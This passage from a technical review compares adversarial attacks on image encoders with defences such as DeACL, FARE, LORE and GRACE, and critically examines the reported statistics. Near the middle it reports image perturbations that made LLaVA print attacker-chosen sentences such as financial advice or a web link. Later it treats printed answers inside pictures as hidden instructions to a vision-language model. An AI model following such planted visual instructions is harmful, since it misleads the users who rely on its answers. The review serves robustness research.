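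They tested 14 training methods for encoders, all with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. On encoders trained on ImageNet, a universal perturbation with a budget of 10/255 had an average success rate of 67% to 83%, depending on the training method. A visible patch covering 3% of the picture in the bottom right corner reached 91% to 95%. In a retrieval test on six encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the universal perturbation lowered mean average precision from 63–81 to 22–25.

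Comparing AdvEncoder with older universal attacks gives some idea of what its additional parts contribute. One older attack, self-supervised perturbation (SSP), only maximises the distortion of the network's internal features. On six ImageNet encoders, SSP succeeded in 46% to 51% of cases and AdvEncoder in 53% to 62%. The improvement is moderate, and the generator may account for part of it.

According to Zhou and colleagues, AdvEncoder also remained highly effective after full fine-tuning, which conflicts with the later result for DINOv2. Both results may be correct, because the experiments differ in many ways. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned with a small amount of data, which probably changed the weights less than full fine-tuning on ImageNet did. They also used a larger budget, a much smaller encoder of a different type, and a perturbation that had to work on many pictures and so could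 not depend on the details of any one.

### A comparison of self-supervised encoders

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares eight ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet, seven without labels and one with labels. The study covers classification on ImageNet and other datasets, segmentation and object detection. It mostly uses task-level attacks, so it doesn't directly test whether an encoder's robustness carries over from task to task. The attacks on segmentation and detection target the outputs of those systems, and most of the 18 attacks on individual ImageNet images target the classifier's output. Many of the 16 universal perturbations are closer to embedding-level attacks because they target internal features without using labels.

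Encoders can rank differently when an attack targets the embedding instead of the classifier's output. Under a weak PGD attack through the classifier, the encoder trained with labels kept an accuracy of 35.3% on ImageNet, the fifth best of the eight, and DINO came last with 25.7%. Under SSP, which targets the embedding, the encoder trained with labels came last with 9.4% and DINO came third with 38.6%. The attacks also differ in budget and in whether each picture gets its own perturbation, so the target is not the only possible cause. Still, these results are a reason not to rank encoders by one kind of attack.

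Çağatan and colleagues conclude that training without labels makes encoders more robust on ImageNet. The best encoder trained this way, MoCoV3, had an average accuracy of 40.5% across all 34 attacks, compared with 34.5% for the encoder trained with labels. However, three of the seven encoders trained without labels scored lower than the one trained with labels.

When the encoder stayed frozen, the loss of accuracy on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the loss on other classification datasets. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.12 for attacks on individual pictures and 0.88 for universal attacks. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight encoders. They also compare robustness on one task with robustness on another, so they do not measure how well embedding displacement predicts task performance.

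One analysis, by Çağatan and colleagues, does include displacement. Under a single-step attack, they divided the change in direction of the class scores by the change in direction of the embedding. A high ratio means that a small change in the embedding produces a large change in the head's scores. On CIFAR-10, the encoder SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. Together with a similar ratio for the size of the change, this ratio explained 56% to 85% of the differences in accuracy loss between frozen encoders, depending on the dataset. With only eight encoders, however, two random predictors would explain about 29% on average, so the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. It is still consistent with the view that damage depends on both the size of the displacement and how the head responds to it.

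In segmentation, all eight systems lost between 73% and 78% of their score with a frozen encoder. Çağatan and colleagues infer that these attacks mainly exploit the segmentation module, so the encoder hardly matters. But these averages over seven attacks may hide differences between encoders. Two of the attacks reduced every system to a score below 1, and a third left every system close to its original score. Attacks this strong or this weak cannot distinguish a robust encoder from a fragile one. Under DDN, an attack of intermediate strength, scores ranged from 3.0 for the encoder trained with labels to 11.1 for VICReg, which was trained without them.

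## Encoders trained to keep embeddings stable, tested on tasks

The most direct test of whether stable embeddings protect downstream tasks is to make an encoder's embeddings more stable and then attack the tasks. Several groups have fine-tuned existing encoders on perturbed images with a loss computed only on embeddings, then attached task heads and run task-level attacks. Their results seem to conflict. One DINO encoder kept most of its accuracy under embedding-level attacks but hardly any under task-level attacks, while similarly trained CLIP encoders kept a useful part of their accuracy under task-level attacks. Differences in the size of the test perturbations probably explain much of the conflict.

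### The DeACL loss

DeACL, short for decoupled adversarial contrastive learning, needs neither labels nor a head. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, start from an ordinary trained encoder f, the teacher, and freeze its weights. They then train another encoder g, the student, to minimise

loss = d(g(x), f(x)) + 2 · d(g(x + δ), g(x))

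where d is a distance that falls as the cosine similarity of two embeddings rises.

The first term compares the two encoders' embeddings of the unchanged photograph x. It penalises the student for embedding a horse in a different direction from the teacher, which keeps the student's embeddings useful. Without this term, the student could minimise the loss by giving every picture the same embedding. The second term penalises embedding displacement, measured as the angle between the student's own embeddings of the perturbed and unchanged photograph. The factor 2 weights stability relative to agreement with the teacher. Neither term limits the length of an embedding.

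For every training image, five steps of PGD search for the perturbation δ that moves the student's embedding furthest from the teacher's embedding of the unperturbed image. The search uses the student's current weights, so the perturbations change as the student improves. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that pulls the perturbed image's embedding directly towards the teacher's, but it worked less well.

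Doing label-free training and adversarial training in separate stages saves time. Training without labels takes many more rounds than training with them, and adversarial training makes each round slower. If each made training ten times as long, doing both at once would take 100 times as long, but doing one after the other would take only about 20 times as long.

In the original test, embedding-level training protected performance on the task. Zhang and colleagues used a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in both training and testing, and fitted a linear probe on unchanged images. The probe classified 80.2% of unchanged images correctly, 54.0% under a 20-step PGD attack on its output, and 45.3% under AutoAttack. However, the teacher, student and probe were all trained on CIFAR-10, the same dataset used for the test.

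### DeACL on a general-purpose encoder

Kowalczuk and colleagues used DeACL to fine-tune a DINO ViT-B/16 encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, for 100 epochs on the same dataset. They then trained linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Their embedding-level attack maximised the Euclidean displacement of the class token for classification and of the patch tokens for the other two tasks. Their task-level attacks maximised the head's loss. For segmentation they used SegPGD, which at first concentrates on pixels that the head still labels correctly and later weights correct and incorrect pixels about equally.

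Each cell below gives the score before and after DeACL. Segmentation scores are mIoU on a scale of 0 to 100. For depth, a lower error is better.

| Task | No attack | Embedding-level attack | Task-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94% → 91% | 1% → 73% | 0% → 2% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 76% → 72% | 0% → 55% | 0% → 3% |
| STL10, accuracy | 98% → 97% | 0% → 83% | 0% → 23% |
| ADE20k, segmentation | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
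| CityScapes, segmentation | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Pascal VOC, segmentation | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |
| NYU-Depth, error | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, the trained encoder was 73% accurate under the embedding-level attack but only 2% accurate under the task-level attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing. STL10 was the only dataset with a clear gain in accuracy under the task-level attack, from 0% to 23%. In depth estimation, DeACL cut the error added by the embedding-level attack by about 64%, but cut the error added by the task-level attack by only about 13%.

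Training for stable embeddings also lowered the segmentation score on unchanged CityScapes street scenes by 9 points, a fifth of its original value. Longer training did not help much. Accuracy under the embedding-level attack rose noticeably in the first ten epochs or so and then levelled off, while robustness to task-level attacks stayed almost flat on everything except STL10.

### Why 73% and 2% are compatible

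The 73% measures accuracy, not displacement, and means that the perturbations found by one particular attack changed relatively few answers. It does not limit how far, or in which direction, other perturbations within the budget can move the embedding.

By the radius theorem of Nern and colleagues, a linear head's answer can change only if the embedding moves at least as far as its margin. Every successful task-level attack therefore moves the image's embedding by at least that margin. On CIFAR-10, attacks reduced accuracy with DeACL from 91% to 2%, so for at least 89% of the images, DeACL had not made the embedding stable enough for the theorem to guarantee that the answer would not change.

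The embedding-level attack may have missed these perturbations because it searched for the largest shift in the embedding rather than for a change in the label. A short shift towards the class boundary can change the label when a much longer one nearly parallel to the boundary does not. The attack may also have stopped at a local maximum. Measuring how far each attack moves the embedding, and comparing that distance with the margins, would show which explanation is right.

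A mismatch between the training and the attack could have contributed. DeACL penalises changes in the embedding's angle, but the attack of Kowalczuk and colleagues maximised Euclidean distance. An attack can increase that distance by lengthening the embedding, which doesn't change the class that a linear probe y = Wz picks. On a vision-language model, Mei and colleagues had found a Euclidean attack much less harmful than a cosine attack. Accuracy in the DINO test might therefore be well below 73% under a cosine attack.

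### One defended encoder, attacked at twice its training budget

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested one defence on one encoder, and the DINOv2 encoders in their comparison had no defence. They attribute the weak protection to differences between the training and test data. The encoder was trained on ImageNet, and STL10, the only dataset with a clear gain, is a subset of ImageNet. This is plausible, but the attack budget may also have contributed, since they fine-tuned the encoder with a budget of 4/255 and attacked it with 8/255.

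*LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) shows how far accuracy can fall when an attack is larger than those used in training. The paper fine-tunes DINOv2 encoders on ImageNet with FARE, another embedding-level loss, at 4/255, then runs task-level attacks on ImageNet itself. The small encoder kept 30.7% accuracy under attack at 4/255 but only 2.9% at 8/255. The next larger one kept 44.0% and 6.5%. An accuracy of 2% at 8/255 is therefore roughly what to expect from an encoder that has gained real robustness at 4/255, even when the training and test data match.

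Both kinds of attack used a budget of 8/255 on the same encoder, so the larger budget cannot explain the gap between them. That gap is the better supported finding, and it shows that accuracy under an embedding-level attack cannot substitute for accuracy under a task-level attack.

There is also some doubt about how the encoder was trained. Kowalczuk and colleagues describe DeACL as using perturbations computed on the original encoder, but Zhang and colleagues computed them on the student. If the training followed Kowalczuk and colleagues' description, the student was trained only on perturbations that were no longer tailored to its weights, which are much easier to resist. The poor result would then apply to a weaker version of DeACL.

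### TeCoA and FARE

CLIP gives a better test because researchers have trained and attacked its encoders at the same perturbation budgets on many datasets. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares two adversarial fine-tuning methods that differ in what the perturbed image's embedding should be close to.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labels. It embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a horse" for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and uses the cosine similarity between image and sentence as the class score. The loss for an image of class y is

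TeCoA loss = −log [ exp(cos(g(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(g(x + δ), tₖ)) ]

where tₖ is the embedding of the sentence for class k. The attack looks for the δ that raises this loss most, and training adjusts the encoder g to lower it.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses no labels or text. It keeps the embedding of the perturbed image close to the original encoder's embedding of the unchanged image:

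FARE loss = max over allowed δ of ‖g(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

This loss resembles the simpler one that worked less well for DeACL, but it uses Euclidean distance, so it also preserves the embedding's length, which TeCoA's cosine similarity ignores. Changes in length do not affect a classifier that compares only directions, but many vision-language models take the unscaled embedding as input. TeCoA's loss also uses only the ImageNet classes, so it can distort differences that ImageNet does not separate, such as those between some car models.

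A small FARE loss would guarantee embedding-level robustness. The allowed perturbations include no change, so the new encoder's embeddings of the unchanged and perturbed images both lie within √loss of the original encoder's embedding of the unchanged image. By the triangle inequality, they are at most 2√loss apart. However, PGD gives only a lower bound on the true loss, so the trained encoders lack this guarantee.

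Schlarmann and colleagues trained both versions on ImageNet for two epochs, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then tested zero-shot classification on 13 other datasets, using two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, both aimed at the classifier's output. They also measured how far each encoder's embeddings of ImageNet photographs were from the original CLIP's.

| Encoder and training budget | Squared distance to original, unchanged images | Squared distance to original, embedding-level attack at 4/255 | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, task-level attack at 4/255 |
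|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 | 54.2% | 31.9% |

FARE raised average accuracy under task-level attack from 0% to 32.4% without using labels or a head. This is the clearest evidence against generalising from the DINO result. A difference between training and test data can't fully explain the DINO result, since FARE also trained on ImageNet and was tested on other datasets.

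The distances order the five encoders correctly by accuracy on unchanged images, but not by accuracy under attack. TeCoA at 2/255 was nearly three times as far from the original embeddings as FARE at 2/255, in squared distance, but was more robust. The distance under attack combines the shift from fine-tuning with the shift from the attack, while embedding displacement usually means only the latter. TeCoA's embeddings may be quite stable around their new positions. Schlarmann and colleagues call the FARE encoders the most stable, but their measurements show only that these encoders stay closest to the original CLIP.

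The comparison with DINO is limited because Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10 images at their original small size, which gives the attacker fewer colour values to change. Nern and colleagues had found that enlarging CIFAR-10 images made their encoder far easier to attack. FARE's 34.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack may therefore partly reflect the smaller images, though it also reached 64.1% on the larger photographs of Caltech-101.

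One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, consists of tissue images in two classes. FARE at 4/255 scored 50.0% on it without an attack and 50.2% under attack. A classifier that gave every image the same answer would do about as well and be perfectly robust. Without PCAM, FARE's average under attack is 31.0% and TeCoA's is 30.9%, so FARE's small lead nearly disappears. FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is its higher accuracy on unchanged images.

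Even FARE loses a lot of accuracy on some tasks. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, its accuracy without an attack fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet labels, was more accurate than FARE on ImageNet both without an attack (75.2% vs. 70.4%) and with one (44.3% vs. 33.3%). Training on a task's labels seems to help more on that task than preserving the embedding does, at least at this perturbation budget.

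### FARE inside a vision-language model

Because FARE trains its encoder to preserve the original embeddings, a developer can put that encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining anything else. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5. They ran attacks through the whole model, using correct captions and answers to compute the loss, and kept attacking the images that had withstood earlier attempts. They scored captions with CIDEr and answers by accuracy.

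| Image encoder and training budget | Captions, no attack | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, no attack | Questions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

With FARE at 4/255, the caption score under the strongest attack rose from 3.1 to 40.9, still 60% below the same model's score without an attack. TeCoA was slightly better at answering questions under attack but worse on unchanged pictures. Results for OpenFlamingo, which combines CLIP with a different language model, were similar. Averaged over four datasets, FARE at 4/255 raised the score under a 4/255 attack from 0.4 to 14.3 and lowered the score without an attack from 53.0 to 47.5.

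It is somewhat surprising that this worked, because the FARE loss used only the class token, while both language models read all of the encoder's tokens, and LLaVA takes them from the second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues report that including every token in the loss used more memory without improving the results. In CLIP, at least, stabilising one output vector can make other internal vectors more robust too, though the mathematics does not guarantee this.

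They also tried to make LLaVA print exact sentences chosen by an attacker, such as financial advice or a link to a website. The attack succeeded on all 150 combinations of image and sentence with the original encoder and on none with FARE at 4/255. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate against FARE could still be as high as about 2%.

Attack success in these tests depended heavily on the number of steps. At 2/255, attacks on the original model succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in every case with 10,000. A researcher who stopped at 500 steps might have concluded that an undefended model was considerably robust.

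Besides lowering caption scores, FARE lowers LLaVA's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original encoder, 80.8 with FARE trained at 2/255, and 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255. Training at 2/255 preserves more ability on ordinary pictures but gives less protection against stronger attacks, so the right choice depends on how likely such attacks are.

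### Limiting the cost with a constraint

FARE's loss contains only the worst-case image, so it affects unchanged images indirectly. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that this made training unstable at larger perturbation budgets such as 8/255, and accuracy on unchanged images dropped sharply early in training. They also tested a simple remedy, a fixed penalty for moving the embeddings of unchanged images, which improved robustness but greatly reduced accuracy on those images.

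Their method, LORE, sets a limit instead:

minimise the average of [ max over allowed δ of ‖g(x + δ) − f(x)‖² ]

subject to ‖g(x) − f(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖f(x)‖² for almost every image x

With ρ = 0.1, fine-tuning may move the embedding of an unchanged image by at most about 32% of its length. A small additional network sets a penalty for each image, and training raises the penalty when the embedding moves past this limit. The limit also means that the image's cosine similarity to any text embedding can change by at most 2√ρ, or 0.63 at ρ = 0.1. This bound is too loose to explain by itself why zero-shot classification keeps working.

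Khodabandeh and colleagues compared the two methods on DINOv2 with a fixed ImageNet classifier. They attacked the classifier's output with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Encoder and training budget | Method | No attack | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 4/255 | FARE | 69.2% | 30.7% | 2.9% |
| ViT-S, 4/255 | LORE | 77.3% | 30.3% | 5.8% |
| ViT-S, 8/255 | FARE | 55.1% | 30.0% | 8.1% |
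| ViT-S, 8/255 | LORE | 75.1% | 36.8% | 13.7% |
| ViT-B, 8/255 | FARE | 69.4% | 44.1% | 16.0% |
| ViT-B, 8/255 | LORE | 80.5% | 48.5% | 21.8% |

LORE's advantage over FARE was largest at the training budget of 8/255, where FARE lost the most accuracy on unchanged images. On the small encoder trained at 4/255, the two methods were about equally robust to attacks at 4/255, but LORE's accuracy on unchanged images was 8 percentage points higher.

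The results were similar for zero-shot classification with a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32. Without an attack, the original encoder averaged 64.0%, while the versions trained at 4/255 averaged 44.7% with FARE and 50.2% with LORE. Under a task-level attack at 4/255, FARE averaged 18.2% and LORE 22.5%. LORE still leads if PCAM is left out. These losses are large for most uses. Even LORE lost almost 14 points on ordinary images and misclassified more than three-quarters of attacked ones.

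Adding a constraint cannot lower the minimum achievable training loss, because it only rules out some encoders. Khodabandeh and colleagues attribute the better results to training that avoids poor solutions. If they are right, FARE's figures understate what embedding-level training can achieve, and some of FARE's loss of ordinary accuracy comes from its training procedure. Their experiments do not show how far better training could reduce the trade-off.

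### A defence that claims no cost

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, aim to add robustness without losing any ordinary accuracy. Their system, ZePAD, runs each picture through three encoders with separate heads. Two are public encoders that they fine-tune on perturbed images, using labels and a loss that preserves the pattern of distances between embeddings. They train the third only on unperturbed data from the user. The system then averages the three heads' predictions, with each head weighted by

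c = m · exp(3(m − 0.5))

where m is the highest probability the head gives to any class. A head that is 90% sure gets about six times the weight of one that is 50% sure. The idea is that the encoder trained on unperturbed data will be most confident about ordinary pictures, and the other two about attacked ones.

The main test used AdvEncoder, the universal perturbation of Zhou and colleagues, at 10/255. Averaged over 11 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack from 22.4% to 78.3%. Accuracy without an attack barely changed on CIFAR-10 (93.3% to 93.6%) and STL10 (82.6% to 82.5%), but rose from 66.4% to 94.6% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. The SVHN gain probably has little to do with robustness, because ZePAD's encoders, unlike the baseline's encoder, had been trained on SVHN.

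In a further test of ZePAD with ten pairs of public encoders, average accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images fell by 1.9 percentage points, and one pair lost 6.3, so "zero sacrifice" is not literally true. ZePAD also took about 30% longer per batch of images than the single-encoder baseline and used more than twice as much memory.

The robustness figures are more doubtful, because Lei and colleagues did not optimise perturbations against the complete system. Even in their "white-box" test, the attacker knew both public encoders but used attacks that ignore the heads, and had no access to the encoder trained on the user's data. A test of FARE shows how much indirect attacks can overstate robustness. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to fool LLaVA with the original CLIP, using a budget of 4/255, then gave them to LLaVA with FARE, which had a caption score of 105.3. When they attacked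 the FARE version directly at the same budget, the score was 40.9.

Much of ZePAD's protection seems to come from this kind of mismatch. In one of its experiments, on animal photographs, a single encoder scored 35.5% under attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial training raised this to 59.4%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 74.7%. About 60% of the gain therefore came from using encoders that the perturbation did not fit. The mismatch helps against an attacker who prepares one perturbation for a public encoder, but it doesn't show that the embeddings are stable or that the system would survive a task-level attack.

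### GRACE and the stability of class averages

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, return to a single CLIP encoder. Their method, GRACE, fine-tunes it for ImageNet classification with labels and combines three measures against instability:

- It freezes the original weights and trains only small corrections to them, so the encoder stays close to the original.
- It perturbs these corrections during training, so that the encoder also works with slightly different weights.
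- It penalises differences between three embeddings of the same picture: one from the unchanged picture, one from an adversarially perturbed version, and one computed with the perturbed weights.

Under a PGD attack at 4/255, GRACE kept 22.4% accuracy. WiSE-FT, a fine-tuning method that also stays close to the original weights but uses no adversarial training, kept 0%. Chopra and colleagues report that GRACE improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 10.8%. On other versions of ImageNet, such as those with a different style of picture, its average accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 57.4% for the original CLIP. Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy very little here, partly because fine-tuning with labels improves ImageNet accuracy anyway. Measuring its effect on accuracy would require comparing GRACE with a model fine-tuned for equally long on the same labels without adversarial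 training.

Chopra and colleagues also measured stability directly. For each class, they compared the average embedding of unchanged pictures with that of attacked ones. The cosine similarity was 0.48 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.57 for WiSE-FT, 0.72 for TeCoA and 0.85 for GRACE. They take the high value for GRACE as a sign of stable representations, but a class average can stay in place while the individual embeddings move. If an attack moved half of the horse embeddings in one direction and the other half equally far in the opposite direction, the average would not change. Despite the similarity of 0.85, the classifier with GRACE was still wrong on 77.6% of the attacked pictures.

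## Do stability scores predict task performance?

Few developers can afford to retrain an encoder for stability. Most want to choose among existing encoders or know which image changes will cause problems. A stability score would help if it predicted task performance, but two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether it does. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 between a geometric score and a classifier's loss of accuracy across nine common image edits. Ismalej and colleagues report that ranking adversarial defences by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking them by geometry.

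The two studies test different predictions. The first compares edits on one encoder with one head, so the class boundaries and the scale of the embedding space stay the same. The boundaries, margins and scale can all differ between encoders or defences, as can the displacement. Even on a single encoder, margins differ from picture to picture. A score could therefore predict which edits do the most harm and still fail to identify the best encoder or the pictures a classifier will get wrong.

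### Which perturbations do the most damage

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* computes stability scores for six encoders, four from the CLIP family and two from the DINOv2 family, and reports task results for two of the six. A large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) classified images without a trained head, and the largest DINOv2 model (ViT-g/14) classified images with a linear probe and also estimated depth. The researchers applied each edit at five strengths from a range they considered realistic, such as JPEG quality settings from 30 to 70, and averaged the results.

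The first row of the table gives the results on unedited pictures. The other rows give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, or in depth error. Food101 is a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

| Edit | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet, DINOv2 | Food101, CLIP | Food101, DINOv2 | Depth error, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 0.35 |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 | 0.00 |
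| Brightness | −2.1 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −3.3 | +0.01 |
| Fog | −2.4 | −0.5 | −3.7 | −3.2 | +0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | −2.4 | −0.9 | −5.4 | −4.4 | +0.02 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 | +0.02 |
| Elastic distortion | −4.9 | −1.6 | −4.8 | −4.5 | +0.03 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 | +0.12 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 | +0.04 |
| Glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 | +0.03 |

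Average loss of accuracy correlated with average DivergenceRadius, the radius of the smallest ball around all versions of a picture. On ImageNet the correlation was 0.92 for CLIP and 0.89 for DINOv2, and on Food101 it was 0.94 and 0.93. The simpler cosine measure did almost as well, with correlations of 0.91, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.92 in the same order.

Each correlation comes from only nine averages. If the nine edits were a random sample of possible edits, a correlation of 0.89 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55 to 0.98. The relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

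The correlation between scores and losses may also have little to do with the particular encoder. Some of the nine edits are harsher than others, and a harsh edit tends to move embeddings further and cause more errors on any encoder. As a rough test of this, CLIP's losses in the table correlate with DINOv2's across the nine edits at 0.95 on ImageNet and 0.98 on Food101. Both figures are higher than the correlation of either encoder's losses with its own score. A developer who wanted to know which edits harm DINOv2 could have looked up CLIP's losses instead of measuring DINOv2's embeddings. The radius still has the practical advantage of needing no labels.

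For depth estimation, frost moved the embeddings furthest and raised the error most, from 0.35 to 0.47. No other edit raised it by more than 0.04. The study reports no correlation between embedding movement and depth error, and one calculated from these averages would depend mostly on frost.

Fog and JPEG compression are not chosen to move an embedding toward the nearest class boundary, so a larger movement is more likely to cross it by chance. An attacker can choose an edit that moves the embedding toward the boundary, so even a small movement may cross it. A high correlation across these common edits is therefore not evidence that the score predicts robustness to attacks.

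### The same pattern in vision-language models

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compares how far a model's internal representations move with the answers it gives to questions about pictures. The main model was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, and the main test was SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions. The researchers drew four separate samples of 3,500 questions and changed each picture in six ways, ranging from a sideways shift of up to 16 pixels (the mildest) to printed text such as "Answer is B" (the most disruptive).

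They measured movement in the last layer of the language model, at the last token before the answer. This vector depends on both the question and the picture, unlike an embedding from the image encoder alone. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Change to the picture | Cosine similarity to the original vector | Answers that changed | Net change in accuracy, points |
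|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 0.989 | 6.2% | −0.3 |
| Padding or cropping | 0.988 | 6.5% | −0.3 |
| Rescaling | 0.984 | 7.9% | +0.3 |
| Rescaling and padding | 0.981 | 8.0% | −0.7 |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 0.963 | 12.2% | −1.8 |
| Printed text | 0.866 | 19.2% | +1.9 |

Changes that moved the vector further always altered more answers. Wani and colleagues tested eight kinds of change on two sizes of another model, Gemma-3, and found almost the same pattern. In each size, ranking the changes by how far they moved the vector gives the same order as ranking them by how many answers they altered, except that one pair of neighbours is swapped. As with the nine image edits, much of this could reflect how harsh each change is.

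Movement predicted altered answers much better than it predicted lost accuracy. Shifting the pictures turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. Printed text caused the most movement and raised accuracy. The gain came from the test's design. The text always named an option that the model had not chosen, so it could name the correct option only when the model had been wrong.

Printed text is also an unusual perturbation because the model can read it. When Wani and colleagues printed random characters of the same size instead of answers, 6.4% of the model's answers changed, compared with only 4.3% for an empty box. They therefore treat the printed answers as a hidden instruction to the language model rather than as a fault of its vision.

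### Which pictures will fail

A score that predicts average accuracy over thousands of images well may be useless for a single image. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* claims to predict results for individual images. It defines an image's accuracy under an edit as the share of edit strengths at which the classifier labels the image correctly. The researchers fitted a line predicting accuracy from the stability score on half the images and tested it on the other half. The mean squared errors they plot for classification are on the order of 0.001.

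A mean squared error of 0.001 is too small to be the error for single images. Most images are probably classified correctly at every strength or incorrectly at every strength. If 65% of images had an accuracy of 1 and the rest had 0, predicting 0.65 for all of them would give a mean squared error of 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23. An error as small as 0.001 would mean that the score explained more than 99% of the variance in accuracy between images.

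A stability score that uses no labels cannot predict task performance. CLIP mislabels 31.6% of unedited ImageNet pictures, and a mislabelled picture stays mislabelled if an edit doesn't move its embedding. Suppose a correctly labelled picture of a horse and a mislabelled picture of a dog both have a radius of zero. Their accuracies under the edit are 1 and 0, but any line fitted to the radius predicts the same accuracy for both.

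The errors probably refer to averages over groups of images. For its chart of depth estimation, the study ranked the 654 test images by score, divided them into four equal groups and plotted each group's average. Averaging about 160 images removes almost all of the variation that makes individual failures hard to predict.

Grouping also does not explain why accuracy falls as the radius grows. Pictures that are blurry or show several objects may have unstable embeddings and be hard to classify even without an edit. The study plots the radius against accuracy after the edit, so part of the downward trend could have existed before it. Plotting how much accuracy each group loses would separate the effect of the edit from the pictures' original difficulty.

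Wani and colleagues describe the opposite mismatch, in which a model gives the same answer although its internal vectors have moved a long way. They had Qwen3-VL-2B answer in its own words, with the options in view, and averaged the vectors of the words it wrote. Printed text moved this average by a mean cosine distance of 0.177, which is 78% of the mean distance between unrelated pictures (0.228). Shifting the picture moved the average by only 4% of the distance between unrelated pictures.

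The 78% is an average over all answers, changed and unchanged, but a rough calculation suggests that much of the movement occurred where the answer stayed the same. Suppose the movement in the 19% of cases where the chosen option changed equalled the distance between unrelated pictures. The movement in the other 81% must then have averaged 0.165, or 72% of that distance.

The meaning of this movement is less clear. Wani and colleagues recorded a changed answer only when a different option became the most probable, but they took these vectors from a freely written answer. The same option could remain the most probable while the model wrote a different sentence, for instance one that repeats the printed text, and the change in wording would move the vectors. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions on vectors taken before the answer and from answers limited to the options.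 Those vectors moved less, with mean cosine similarities under printed text between 0.866 and 0.963, compared with 0.820 for the freely written answers.

The effect was also much weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where printed text moved the same kind of vector by 18% of the distance between unrelated pictures. Even in Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect varied greatly between pictures, with a standard deviation of 89% of the distance between unrelated pictures. This is larger than the mean, so a minority of pictures whose vectors moved extremely far must account for much of the average.

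An embedding can move a long way parallel to a decision boundary without changing the model's answer. Wani and colleagues argue that such movement is a warning sign because the model may fail under a further change. This is plausible, but they do not test whether the pictures whose embeddings moved furthest were more likely to fail later. If large movement is used to predict a changed answer, each picture that moved far but kept its answer is a false alarm. There were also misses, since shifting the pictures moved their embeddings only a little but still changed 6.2% of the answers.

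Wani and colleagues did compare changed answers with the whole sample for another geometric measure, Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring patches. It rises when the picture's representation becomes less smooth. Shifting a picture raised the energy by 10.3 on average over all cases and by 15.3 where the answer changed, but the standard deviation was about 68. For rotation, the average change was −72.7 over all cases and −66.8 where the answer changed, so the disturbance was slightly smaller in the failures. They say that failures generally come with larger disturbances, but the differences are far too small to predict which individual answers will change.

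### Which encoder will hold up best

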